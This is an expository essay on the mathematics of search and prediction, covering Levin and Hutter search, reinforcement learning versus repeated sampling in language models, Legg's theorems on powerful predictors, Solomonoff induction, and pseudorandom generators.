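Hutter's algorithm removes both the factor 2ˡ and the need to check answers. It starts from any correct description of the task, such as a slow program that does it, and runs three processes at once. The first uses 10 per cent of the time to go through all proofs in a formal logic. Whenever a proof shows that some program always gives the same results as the original within a stated time limit, it adds that program to a list. The second uses another 10 per cent to calculate these limits for the given instance and keep track of the lowest. The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, until a run finishes.

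Hutter proved that if a program provably does the task within t(x) steps on instance x, and computing that limit takes time b(x), then his algorithm takes at most 5 · t(x) + d · b(x) + c steps, where d and c depend on the program but not on x. Time limits are usually quick to compute, so on large enough instances the algorithm takes only about five times as long as the fastest method anyone could prove correct. Hutter uses matrix multiplication as an example. If OpenAI's claimed exponent of 9/4 stands, his algorithm, published in 2002, already multiplies sufficiently large n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps.

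The drawback is the size of c, which grows roughly as 2 to the power of the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 125 characters has 1,000 bits, which already puts c above 10³⁰⁰. Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous".

Hutter also had to get around a theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967. Blum showed that some computable problems have no fastest program, even roughly. For any program that solves such a problem in t steps, another needs only about log t steps on all but finitely many inputs, and that program can be improved in the same way, without end. The successive programs get longer, and no algorithm can list them. Hutter's algorithm avoids the difficulty by ignoring every program that lacks a proof of correctness. For problems with checkable answers, no program can beat universal search by more than a constant factor once checking time is counted, so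 Levin's bound rules out such an endless sequence. Blum built his artificial problems for the proof, so we can infer little from them about the prospects for improving practical software.

In terms of growth rate alone, no algorithm for checkable problems can beat universal search, which was published in 1973. Every faster solver since then has gained its speed by avoiding universal search's constant factor.

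### What one bit of guidance is worth

The share 2⁻ˡ is also the probability of writing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes Levin's search with an arbitrary probability P in place of 2⁻ˡ, so that the search takes about 1/P times the program's own running time. P can come from experience with earlier problems.

The argument applies to anything that makes guesses. If each independent guess is right with probability q, finding a right answer takes 1/q guesses on average. The chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 1/q guesses and about 95 per cent after three times as many. The number of bits still missing is log₂(1/q), so each extra bit of guidance doubles q and halves the expected number of guesses.

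A solution might consist of 20 instructions, each chosen from 32 possibilities. Blind search needs 5 bits per instruction, or 100 bits in all, and takes about 40 trillion years at a billion tries per second. Suppose a model trained on similar solutions has the modest skill of giving the right instruction a probability of one half at every step. Each instruction then takes only one bit to specify, so the solution is 20 bits long under the learned code, and the search needs about a million tries, which take a millisecond at the same speed.

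The model shortens the codes for some solutions by lengthening the codes for others, as a file compressor does. Suppose it gives half the probability to one instruction at each step and divides the other half equally among the remaining 31. A solution without that instruction takes about 119 bits to encode, and the search for it takes more than 500,000 times as long as blind search. The learned code helps only if future problems resemble the ones it was learned from.

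A proposer that doubles q but needs twice as much compute for each guess saves no compute. The search also needs a way to recognise the right answer. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has this built in, because an automatic test scores the programs that its language model proposes.

### Training against search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reported an early measurement of how much search a better-trained proposer saves. The study used Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a rhombus-shaped board and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using the method of AlphaZero. Like its predecessor AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a network with search, but it learns entirely from games against itself.

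Jones then varied how far some of the finished programs could search on the 9 × 9 board, from 1 to 512 positions per move. At equal playing strength, ten times as much training compute (3.3 bits) replaced about fifteen times as much search (3.9 bits), until only one position was left to search. Training happens once, whereas every move needs a search, so on these figures tenfold training reduces total compute once players would otherwise use about ten times the original training compute on searching. The rate surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. His explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

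The training compute needed for perfect play still grew exponentially, increasing sevenfold each time the board gained one row and one column.

In Jones's Hex experiments, a program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. The odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. The player with more compute would hold two of the three numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the highest. Jones treats this agreement as a possible coincidence, but it would be expected if playing Hex amounted to sampling strategies and keeping the best.

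### Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes, so for every problem it has some probability q of writing a correct answer. Developers raise q with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

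Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this training. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models (those without this training) overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can't account for much of this, because when the researchers read the base model's working on the 25 hardest school problems it had solved in one test set, they found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. They concluded that training had mostly raised q on problems the base model could already solve.

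Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give enough figures in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* to work out an exchange rate. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
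| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

One attempt by the trained model does about as well as four by the base model, a saving of two bits. Sixty-four attempts do about as well as 128 by the base model, and at 256 the trained model has no advantage. Two bits overstates the saving in compute, because the trained model's answers were twice as long, at about 6,500 tokens against 3,250.

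These percentages also assume that each attempt can be checked against the right answer. Without that check, a user might take the most common answer among 16 attempts by the base model. Averaged over the four competition years, that answer was right for about 17 per cent of the problems, although at least one of the 16 attempts was right for 30 per cent.

The gain from training comes from few decisions. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write and switched to the trained model only where its most likely next token differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4 per cent of tokens. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement on a single attempt. At 256 attempts the hybrid solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, clearly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a step,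 but inserting the word by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. The researchers also spent extra compute resampling passages to favour answers to which the base model already gave a high probability. This helped by two or three points on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on competition problems.

In some settings, a model solves fewer tasks after training than before if it gets several attempts at each. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and trained models on tasks that require several steps with software tools. With up to 128 attempts per task, most base models overtook their trained versions. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model did so at about three attempts in a simulated online shop. Training raised the share of tasks that Gemma always solved from zero to 26 per cent, but it also raised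 the share it never solved from 12 to 44 per cent.

An average can improve while this happens. Suppose a model solves each of ten tasks with probability 0.3. On average, it scores 30 per cent with one attempt per task and about 97 per cent with ten. If training then makes it always solve five of the tasks and always fail the other five, it scores 50 per cent however many attempts it gets. However, Oh and colleagues switched off the trained models' extended reasoning in the experiment, and many people would use that mode on hard tasks.

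Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning only reshuffles what a model can already do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost others because of overtraining on easy problems, so the total number of solvable problems hid the gain. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised the total on difficult benchmarks. In *KARL* (2026), an agent's best score in two attempts after three rounds of training was higher than the base model's best in sixteen, a saving of more than three bits. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of solvable problems and long training can widen it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*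 (2026) supports the reshuffling view. It examines 29 school problems that a small model's most likely answer got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

Much of this dispute is about how large q must be before a model counts as able to solve a problem. A model that gives every token some probability gives every answer a q above zero, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed with astronomically many samples. A test with 256 attempts can detect a q down to roughly 1/256, or eight bits. If training raised q for a problem from 2⁻⁶⁰ to 2⁻³, it would turn a hopeless search into an easy one, and whether to call that a new ability would hardly matter.

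Reinforcement learning of this kind is limited, though, because it needs successes to learn from. If q is 1/1,000 and the model makes eight attempts per problem, as in some of Yue and colleagues' experiments, fewer than one in a hundred sets of eight contains a right answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that methods in this family make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. According to the survey, new abilities are most likely to appear near the edge of what the model can already do. The missing bits can also come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at both small and large numbers of attempts.

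### Open problems at a fixed price

Competition problems have known answers, so a model's training data may include similar ones. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test on problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 open ones that he considered difficult and important. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Levin's method also assumes that answers are hard to find but easy to verify, although writing a proof in Lean can itself be a large job. For an earlier Erdős problem, the formal version of an 18-page proof came to 1.2 million lines.

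Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so it succeeded with roughly half as many tokens for the same money. The difference in results is small, but Astra's successes were probably not luck. Counting the benchmark run and later ones, it solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. Epoch AI did not report repeated attempts by the older models, so their q on these problems could be anything from zero to fairly high.

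Further spending on Astra brought its total to five problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so eleven times the money bought two and a half times as many solutions. Even this comparison overstates what the extra spending achieved. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that during the benchmark run Astra had already disproved one of the three additional conjectures, a problem Erdős first posed in 1931, but the result didn't count because it cost $405.

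The results suggest that q varies greatly between problems. Astra solved each of the remaining two problems in one attempt out of three. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others, which suggests an average success rate of less than 2 per cent on those problems. The evidence for any single problem is much weaker, since a system with a one-in-five chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", and they estimate that the expected cost of a solution at the original budget is about $10,000. The additional solutions cost several times as much, as expected once the problems with a high q have been solved.

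Better proposers may have led to more solutions within weeks. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by any source, many of them in the manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. Astra had failed on 12 of the 17 in every attempt reported on 1 September. Adamczewski and Bloom had complained that announcements of AI mathematics often leave out the number of failed attempts and the compute spent. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how much of such a jump comes from a higher q and how much from more attempts.

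## Legg's theorems on powerful predictors

Unlike a search program, which can test each answer it finds, a predictor has to commit to a guess before the next symbol appears. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction nevertheless weights programs as Levin's search does, giving a program of length l a weight of 2⁻ˡ. Its method can be stated in a few lines and learns every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. In 2006 Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, proved that no computable method can be both almost as simple and almost as general.

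### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method keeps every program whose output agrees with the symbols seen so far. It adds up the weights of the programs that continue with 0 and of those that continue with 1, then divides the probability between the two symbols in that proportion. Suppose the symbols so far are 010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 16-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives 0 a probability of 64/65. If the next symbol is 0, the method discards the longer program.

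The method learns with few errors. If some program of k bits produces the whole sequence, that program is never eliminated, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2⁻ᵏ. The total starts at no more than 1. Whenever the method gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight disappears, and this can happen at most k times. Always guessing the more likely symbol therefore leads to at most k wrong guesses, even on an infinite sequence, a bound that *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes as tight in a certain sense. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the matching result for probabilities. The probabilities that the method gives to wrong symbols over the whole sequence add up to at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k, plus a constant.

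A similar bound holds for random processes. If a K-bit program describes the process, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is less than K ln 2 plus a constant, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares the predictor to a pupil learning alone, whose total error is no greater than the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it the truth.

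This guarantee depends on keeping all the surviving programs. Legg and colleagues also consider a learner that uses only the currently most plausible hypothesis. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a million, the bound on the total error is about 14 for the full mixture and 21 million for the single-hypothesis learner. The single-hypothesis learner often does far better than its bound, however.

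Real data usually mix predictable parts with unpredictable ones. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits may follow no rule. Solomonoff's method learns to predict the repeated bits, in that its error on them tends to zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns of this kind the total error grows without limit, though slowly. The sum of the squared errors is finite, and the bound on it is much better for yes-or-no classification. Their example of classification is a program that separates black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple even though the films are complex, and the bound depends only on the complexity of the rule, provided the rule runs within a fixed time limit.

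No computer can carry out Solomonoff's calculation, because no general method can determine whether a program that has matched the data so far will ever print anything more. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, which raises its estimate of each total weight towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall. According to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, the estimates converge, but the user can never tell how far they are from the true values.

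### A failure for every predictor

Legg's predictors are ordinary programs that always return a guess. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right.

Some short predictors learn sequences far more complex than themselves. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a million coin flips and is all zeros after that. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats one string forever, even if the string is a whole encyclopaedia. Legg's work therefore does not imply that a system can learn only things simpler than itself.

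Yet every predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses the last bit it saw. The sequence starts with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, and the second bit is 0. The sequence continues as 101010 and so on, with every guess wrong.

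This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor it defeats. A program can produce it by running the predictor in a loop and reversing each guess, which adds only a fixed number of bits to the predictor's code. Legg states the result as Lemma 3.3, and his later theorems all build on it.

A programmer could patch the predictor to recognise alternation. If it has seen at least two symbols, all alternating, the patched version predicts that they will keep alternating. Otherwise it repeats the last bit, as before. Reversing each guess now gives 10010101 and so on. The patched program is longer than the old one and still fails on a very simple sequence.

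Random guessing doesn't help either. The construction estimates which symbol a randomized predictor is less likely to guess and makes that the next symbol in the sequence. The predictor's chance of guessing correctly on this sequence is therefore never noticeably above one half.

### Putnam's argument and its successors

The construction is much older than Legg's paper. In the mid-twentieth century the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), Carnap believed that a mechanical procedure could often calculate how well given observations support a given prediction, though he did not expect a machine to invent scientific theories.

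Hilary Putnam objected in 1963 that such a procedure should eventually detect every computable pattern and also be computable itself, and that no method can do both. Sterkenburg gives a simplified form of the proof, which uses the construction above with probabilities. At each step, the next symbol in the sequence is one to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence follows a computable rule that the method never learns.

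Solomonoff's paper appeared a year later. One of his proposals was a mixture of all computable probability rules, which he noted is not itself computable. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970 by enlarging the class to include rules from programs that may stop producing output. A list of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … shows why this helps. If every function on the list always gives an answer, then the rule "take the answer of fₓ on x and add 1" defines a function that differs from all of them, so no computable list can be complete. If some functions may give no answer, the new function may be undefined where it should have differed, and there is no contradiction. Levin's enlarged class does contain a universal member.

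Sterkenburg argues that this escape fails when one asks for actual predictions. A computer cannot approximate the universal method's probabilities for the next symbol steadily from below. If it could, it could write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeded one half, write a single 0, and repeat this forever. It would never get stuck writing 1s, because a sequence that ends in endless 1s is computable, and the method must eventually assign a high probability to another 1. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the method would predict it wrongly infinitely often, which contradicts the method's universality. In practice, a user must decide when to stop refining an estimate and act on it. If the user follows a computable rule for this, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

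Sterkenburg thinks this also weakens the common advice to treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard and approximate it. Solomonoff induction has infinitely many versions, one for each universal machine. For any computable predictor, someone could design a universal machine so that the predictor counts as an approximation of that machine's version. The advice therefore doesn't favour one practical method over another.

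Legg took his definition of learning from computer science. In 1967 Mark Gold studied learners that must settle on the right description of a language after revising their guess finitely many times, and in 1972 Janis Barzdin adapted the idea to guessing the next value of a sequence. Philip Dawid showed in 1985 that for every statistical forecasting system there are sequences on which its stated probabilities do not match the actual frequencies. He also observed that a system for a whole family of processes must be more complex than a system for one of them, but he did not relate this to a specific measure of complexity. In 1998 Vladimir V'yugin found an efficient randomised procedure whose output, with high probability, no computable forecasting system can predict. Legg's contribution was to calculate how long a predictor must be to learn all sequences up to a given complexity, and to connect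 this with the limits of mathematical proof.

### How long a powerful predictor must be

By Legg's Theorem 4.3, a predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity at most n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant. Reversing the predictor's guesses produces a sequence it does not learn, so that sequence's complexity must be greater than n. The sequence is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least n minus that number.

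The constant depends on the programming language, and for small n it can make the theorem trivial. If reversing the guesses takes 200 bits of extra code, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the complexity of predictors that learn all sequences of complexity up to 150 bits.

Legg's Lemma 4.2 shows that a predictor of about n bits is also enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs with at most n bits that print symbols forever. To predict the next symbol after observing k symbols, it runs all the programs with at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then picks one whose first k symbols match the data and predicts that program's next symbol. The other programs all stop printing eventually, so once k is large enough, only the h endless programs reach k + 1 symbols. These produce finitely many different sequences, so after enough symbols only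 the correct sequence still matches the data.

Writing down h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, or roughly 1,020 bits for n = 1,000. The rest of the predictor is a short search routine, so almost all of its complexity is in h, which specifies only how many programs to wait for and doesn't describe any patterns. If h were too small, the predictor might always move on before the right program had printed its symbol, and if h were too large, the predictor would eventually wait forever.

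This kind of power takes few extra bits. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 2,000 roughly squares the number of programs covered and adds only about 125 bytes to the predictor. But those bytes are hard to find. If some program could calculate h from n, a predictor would need little more than the roughly log₂ n bits that specify n, and Theorem 4.3 rules that out for large n.

### Sequences that only long predictors learn

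The argument so far leaves open the possibility that every sequence has a short predictor that can learn it, and that a long predictor is needed only to learn the whole collection. For example, one simple predictor fails on the sequence 101010, but another equally simple one learns it.

Legg rules this out in Theorem 6.1. For every n, he constructs a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence has a complexity of only about n. To illustrate the method, suppose the only short predictors are one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1. A combined predictor follows whichever has made fewer errors so far, and follows the first when they are tied. Making each bit the opposite of the combined predictor's guess produces the sequence 101010..., on which both simple predictors are wrong half the time.

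The full proof puts every valid predictor shorter than n bits into the pool. The combined predictor is wrong at every step of the reversed sequence, so whichever predictor has the lowest error count at that step makes another error. The pool is finite, so all the error counts grow without limit, and no predictor in the pool ever learns the sequence. Running the pool requires knowing how many programs shorter than n bits are valid predictors. This is again a number of up to n bits that no program can calculate in general.

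Such sequences are practically impossible to compute, and Legg's Lemma 6.2 explains why. One short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol a program can compute within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It finds the first program, in a fixed order, that reproduces the data and prints one more symbol, and it predicts that symbol. If the prediction is wrong, the program no longer matches the data and is ruled out for good. Only finitely many programs come before the right one, so the errors eventually stop. The predictor doesn't need h, because the time limit determines when it stops running each program.

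The same construction works with any computable time limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The time needed to compute a sequence that only long predictors can learn must therefore repeatedly exceed every such limit that a short program can calculate. The short predictor can learn the output of a deterministic device that emits one symbol per second if a computer can simulate the device with at most an exponential slowdown.

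The short predictor is useless in practice, though. After only 30 symbols it has to run about two billion programs for about two billion steps each, which would take 146 years at a billion steps per second. So program length is a poor measure of how difficult prediction is when time is limited. No practical predictor can predict some sequences that are very quick to compute, such as the output of a good cipher.

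### A limit on proof

Legg's last theorem, Theorem 7.1, limits what can be proved about powerful predictors. It applies to any consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules from which a computer can generate proofs one by one. For each such system, there is a value of n beyond which no predictor can be proved within the system to learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

The proof uses an idea of Gregory Chaitin's. Suppose a program searches all proofs in the system until it finds one showing that some particular predictor has this power for a given n, and then prints that predictor. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes little more than log₂ n bits to write. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a powerful predictor. By Theorem 4.3, such a predictor has no description much shorter than n. For large n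 these two claims contradict each other, so the search never succeeds.

Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. As a rough illustration, suppose the code for the axioms and the search, together with the constant from Theorem 4.3, takes 900 bits. The number 1,000 takes about 18 bits in Legg's encoding. The search program would then use about 918 bits to describe a predictor that needs at least 1,000. This is a contradiction, so no proof can exist for n = 1,000.

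For n = 1,000, mathematicians can write down the general form of the predictor in the construction with h, leaving h blank. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ numbers could fill the blank. Mathematicians can prove that one of them gives a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000, but if Legg's estimate is right, they can never prove which one.

### How much the theorems demand

By Legg's standard, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, no matter how many it makes first. A predictor that always guesses 0 therefore learns a sequence that begins with a trillion coin flips and then turns to zeros, even though it makes about half a trillion errors. The same predictor fails on a sequence of zeros with a 1 at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because its errors never stop, although the fraction of wrong guesses approaches zero. The definition doesn't depend on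 how quickly the predictor learns, whereas Solomonoff's error bound is about speed.

Real systems fail Legg's test at a very low level of complexity. A few dozen characters of code can produce the sequence 101001000100001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the run before. But a language model will fail on it if it reads only the last million symbols and always makes its most likely guess. Once the runs are longer than a million, the model often sees nothing but zeros, and it makes the same guess each time. If that guess is 0, it misses every later 1, and if it is 1, it gets more and more zeros wrong. Either way, the model makes infinitely many errors, however many parameters it has, though few of its users would notice.

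Theorem 4.3 covers every sequence up to a given complexity, and average performance can differ greatly from performance on the worst sequence. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measured this difference for predictors that come close to an ideal mixture without matching it. Suppose a predictor copies the mixture exactly, except that after one opening, to which the mixture assigns a one-in-a-million chance, it predicts the next 10,000 symbols by coin flip. The flaw adds at most 0.01 bits to the predictor's average loss, so it would hardly show up in training. But in an environment that always produces this opening, the predictor predicts all 10,000 symbols by coin flip.

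Li and Teng prove that if a predictor's average loss exceeds the ideal by η, its extra error in an environment of complexity K can be as large as about η · 2ᴷ. The extra error is only proportional to η when averaged over all environments with the mixture's own weights. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the bound on the total error grows roughly as log C + C · η. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can score well on benchmarks and still fail badly in unusual situations.

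Their theorems cannot apply to a computable predictor and Solomonoff's full mixture over an infinite sequence. A computable predictor whose total loss exceeded the mixture's by only a finite amount would learn every computable sequence, which Legg's Lemma 3.3 rules out. The theorems can apply to narrower mixtures, such as one over programs with limited length and running time. Li and Teng cite a proposal by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues to train neural networks on the output of such programs.

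Legg's theorems grant the predictor unlimited time, storage and data, but he points out that the impossibility results also hold when these are limited. Limiting them leaves a subset of the same predictors, so every impossibility result still applies and new ones may appear. He also notes that the proof of Theorem 4.3 carries over to measures of complexity that include computing time, because generating the sequence that defeats a predictor, by reversing each of its guesses, takes hardly longer than making the predictions.

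The more serious difficulty is that if the sequences must be quick to compute but the predictor may take as long as it likes, the short predictor of Lemma 6.2 learns them all. Legg calls this version of the problem trivial. Limiting the memory of the machine that generates the sequence has the same effect, because a machine with limited memory must eventually repeat itself. Legg concludes that a realistic theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and consider how fast a predictor learns. He expected this to be much harder to analyse, and his paper doesn't attempt it.

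Even the restriction to computable sequences is an assumption about the world. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that "Nature is not (to my knowledge) hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Sterkenburg agrees that the assumption is hard to evaluate. If nature produces incomputable sequences, Solomonoff's guarantee does not cover every sequence in nature either.

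Theorem 4.3 requires a more powerful predictor to be a longer program, but it does not show that AI progress needs more computation. A predictor needs only about one extra bit of length for each extra bit of complexity it can handle. A model stored in a gigabyte has eight billion bits, so the length requirement alone would allow it to be powerful in Legg's sense for n in the billions. Length is necessary but far from sufficient, since eight billion bits of recorded sound, for example, will not predict anything. A program cannot escape the bound by rewriting itself, because its first version already describes all the later ones, apart from the few bits that specify how long to run it.

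Weaker demands on predictors allow much more encouraging theorems. Sterkenburg describes a standard one about mixtures. A mixture takes a weighted average of the probabilities given by any pool of predictors, and after each symbol it increases the weight of those that had given that symbol a high probability. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any member of the pool by at most the logarithm of one over that member's starting weight. A mixture of a million equally weighted predictors therefore does at most 20 bits worse than the best of them, even over a trillion symbols. The mixture is computable if its members are, but running it requires running all of them. It can still fail on sequences where every member fails, and which sequences those are depends on the choice of pool.

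### Whether building AI must become experimental

Legg expected that work on very general predictors would at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He reasoned that a theory of prediction that tells programmers exactly what to build is in effect a program, so by Theorem 4.3 a theory of a very powerful predictor must be long, and long theories are hard to analyse. He extended the conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which of their actions will be rewarded.

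Theorem 7.1 can't explain why AI development has become largely experimental. For large n, neither proofs nor experiments can establish that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A test covers only finitely many symbols from finitely many sequences, so a predictor that made errors throughout may later stop making them, and one that was right throughout may later start. The theorem therefore gives no reason to replace proofs with experiments. Mathematicians can also still prove more modest claims, such as the bound for mixtures.

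Legg's less formal point, that long programs are hard to analyse, is stronger. Nobody can work out how a network with billions of parameters will behave by reading the parameters, so researchers learn what such networks can do by testing them, as Jones did with Hex. But the method that produces the network can be short. Code that builds and trains a large network might fit into 100 kilobytes. If it trains on the sequence so far and then guesses the next symbol, it is a predictor of at most 800,000 bits, and nearly everything specific in the trained network comes from the data. By Theorem 4.3, the code must fail to learn some sequences that are hardly more complex than itself. But by Lemma 6.2, a short predictor with unlimited time can learn any sequence that takes no more than exponential time to compute, so Legg's theorems do not imply that developers need long or inelegant learning methods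 for such sequences.

A more likely reason for all the experiments is that nobody has a mathematical description of the text, images and human requests that AI systems handle, so nobody can prove in advance that a learning method's assumptions suit them. Sterkenburg reaches a similar view on philosophical grounds. Since every computable learner must have an inductive bias, he thinks developers gain more from asking which data suit that bias than from trying to approximate a universal predictor.

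## Prediction in limited time: ciphers, weather and world events

The short predictor of Legg's Lemma 6.2 learns any sequence that takes at most exponential time to compute, but it needs exponential time itself, which is too long for a forecaster with a deadline. The output of a good cipher stays unpredictable because nobody can do the computation needed to predict it in time. The weather a month ahead is hard to predict mainly because nobody can measure today's atmosphere exactly enough. Forecasts of elections and wars often fail because the forecaster lacks facts, some of which don't exist yet.

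### Pseudorandom generators and the next-bit test

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random key into a long sequence of bits that looks random. Many ciphers use one. The sender combines the sequence with the message bit by bit, and a receiver with the same key reverses the step. An eavesdropper who could predict the sequence could read the message.

The next-bit test defines what it means for a generator's output to look random. A predictor receives the first bits of the output, but not the key, and guesses the next bit. The generator passes if no polynomial-time predictor, at any position, has more than a negligible edge over a coin flip. "Negligible" means the edge shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows. The test averages over random keys, so passing it is a much stronger property than NP-hardness, which only means that some instances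 are hard.

The test covers every efficient predictor, including those nobody has thought of yet. The Mersenne Twister, the default random number generator in many programming languages, passes most routine checks of randomness but fails this test, because anyone who has seen 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can calculate all the later ones.

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a generator that passes the next-bit test also passes every other efficient test of randomness. Suppose some test raises an alarm 10 percentage points more often on a generator's 1,000-bit outputs than on coin flips. Replacing 1,000 coin flips with the generator's bits, one at a time from the front, then raises the alarm rate by 10 points in total, so at some position a single replacement raises it by at least 0.01 points. To predict the bit at that position, a predictor puts a random guess after the generator's earlier bits,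 fills the remaining places with coin flips and runs the test. If the alarm sounds it keeps the guess, and otherwise it reverses it. This prediction is right at least 50.01 per cent of the time. So if no efficient predictor has even a tiny edge, no efficient test can distinguish the output from coin flips.

### What a 256-bit key hides

ChaCha20, a cipher widely used on the internet, expands a 256-bit key into a long stream of bits. Its code fits on a page or two, and a laptop can produce a gigabyte of output in a few seconds. By the measure of the previous section, that gigabyte is very simple, because the code and the key describe all of it.

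A predictor with unlimited time can learn the sequence. It starts with all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, about 10⁷⁷, and drops each key whose output contradicts the bits seen so far. It then predicts the next bit that most of the remaining keys produce. Like Solomonoff's method, it makes at most one error per bit of the key, or 256 in all. After 300 bits, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in 18 trillion. Fewer than 40 bytes of output therefore contain almost all the information needed to predict the rest.

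A machine that tests a billion billion keys per second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. The cipher's user can cancel a thousandfold increase in the machine's speed by adding ten bits to the key, which takes almost no extra computation. Even a quantum computer, which could search the keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps, would take ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second.

This assumes that an attacker can do no better than search, which nobody has proved. In the 1990s Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby completed a proof that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. If P equals NP, there are none, because a correct input is easy to check and would then be easy to find. Nobody knows whether the converse holds. P could differ from NP while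 the hard instances are too rare, or too difficult to find, for anyone to build a cipher from them.

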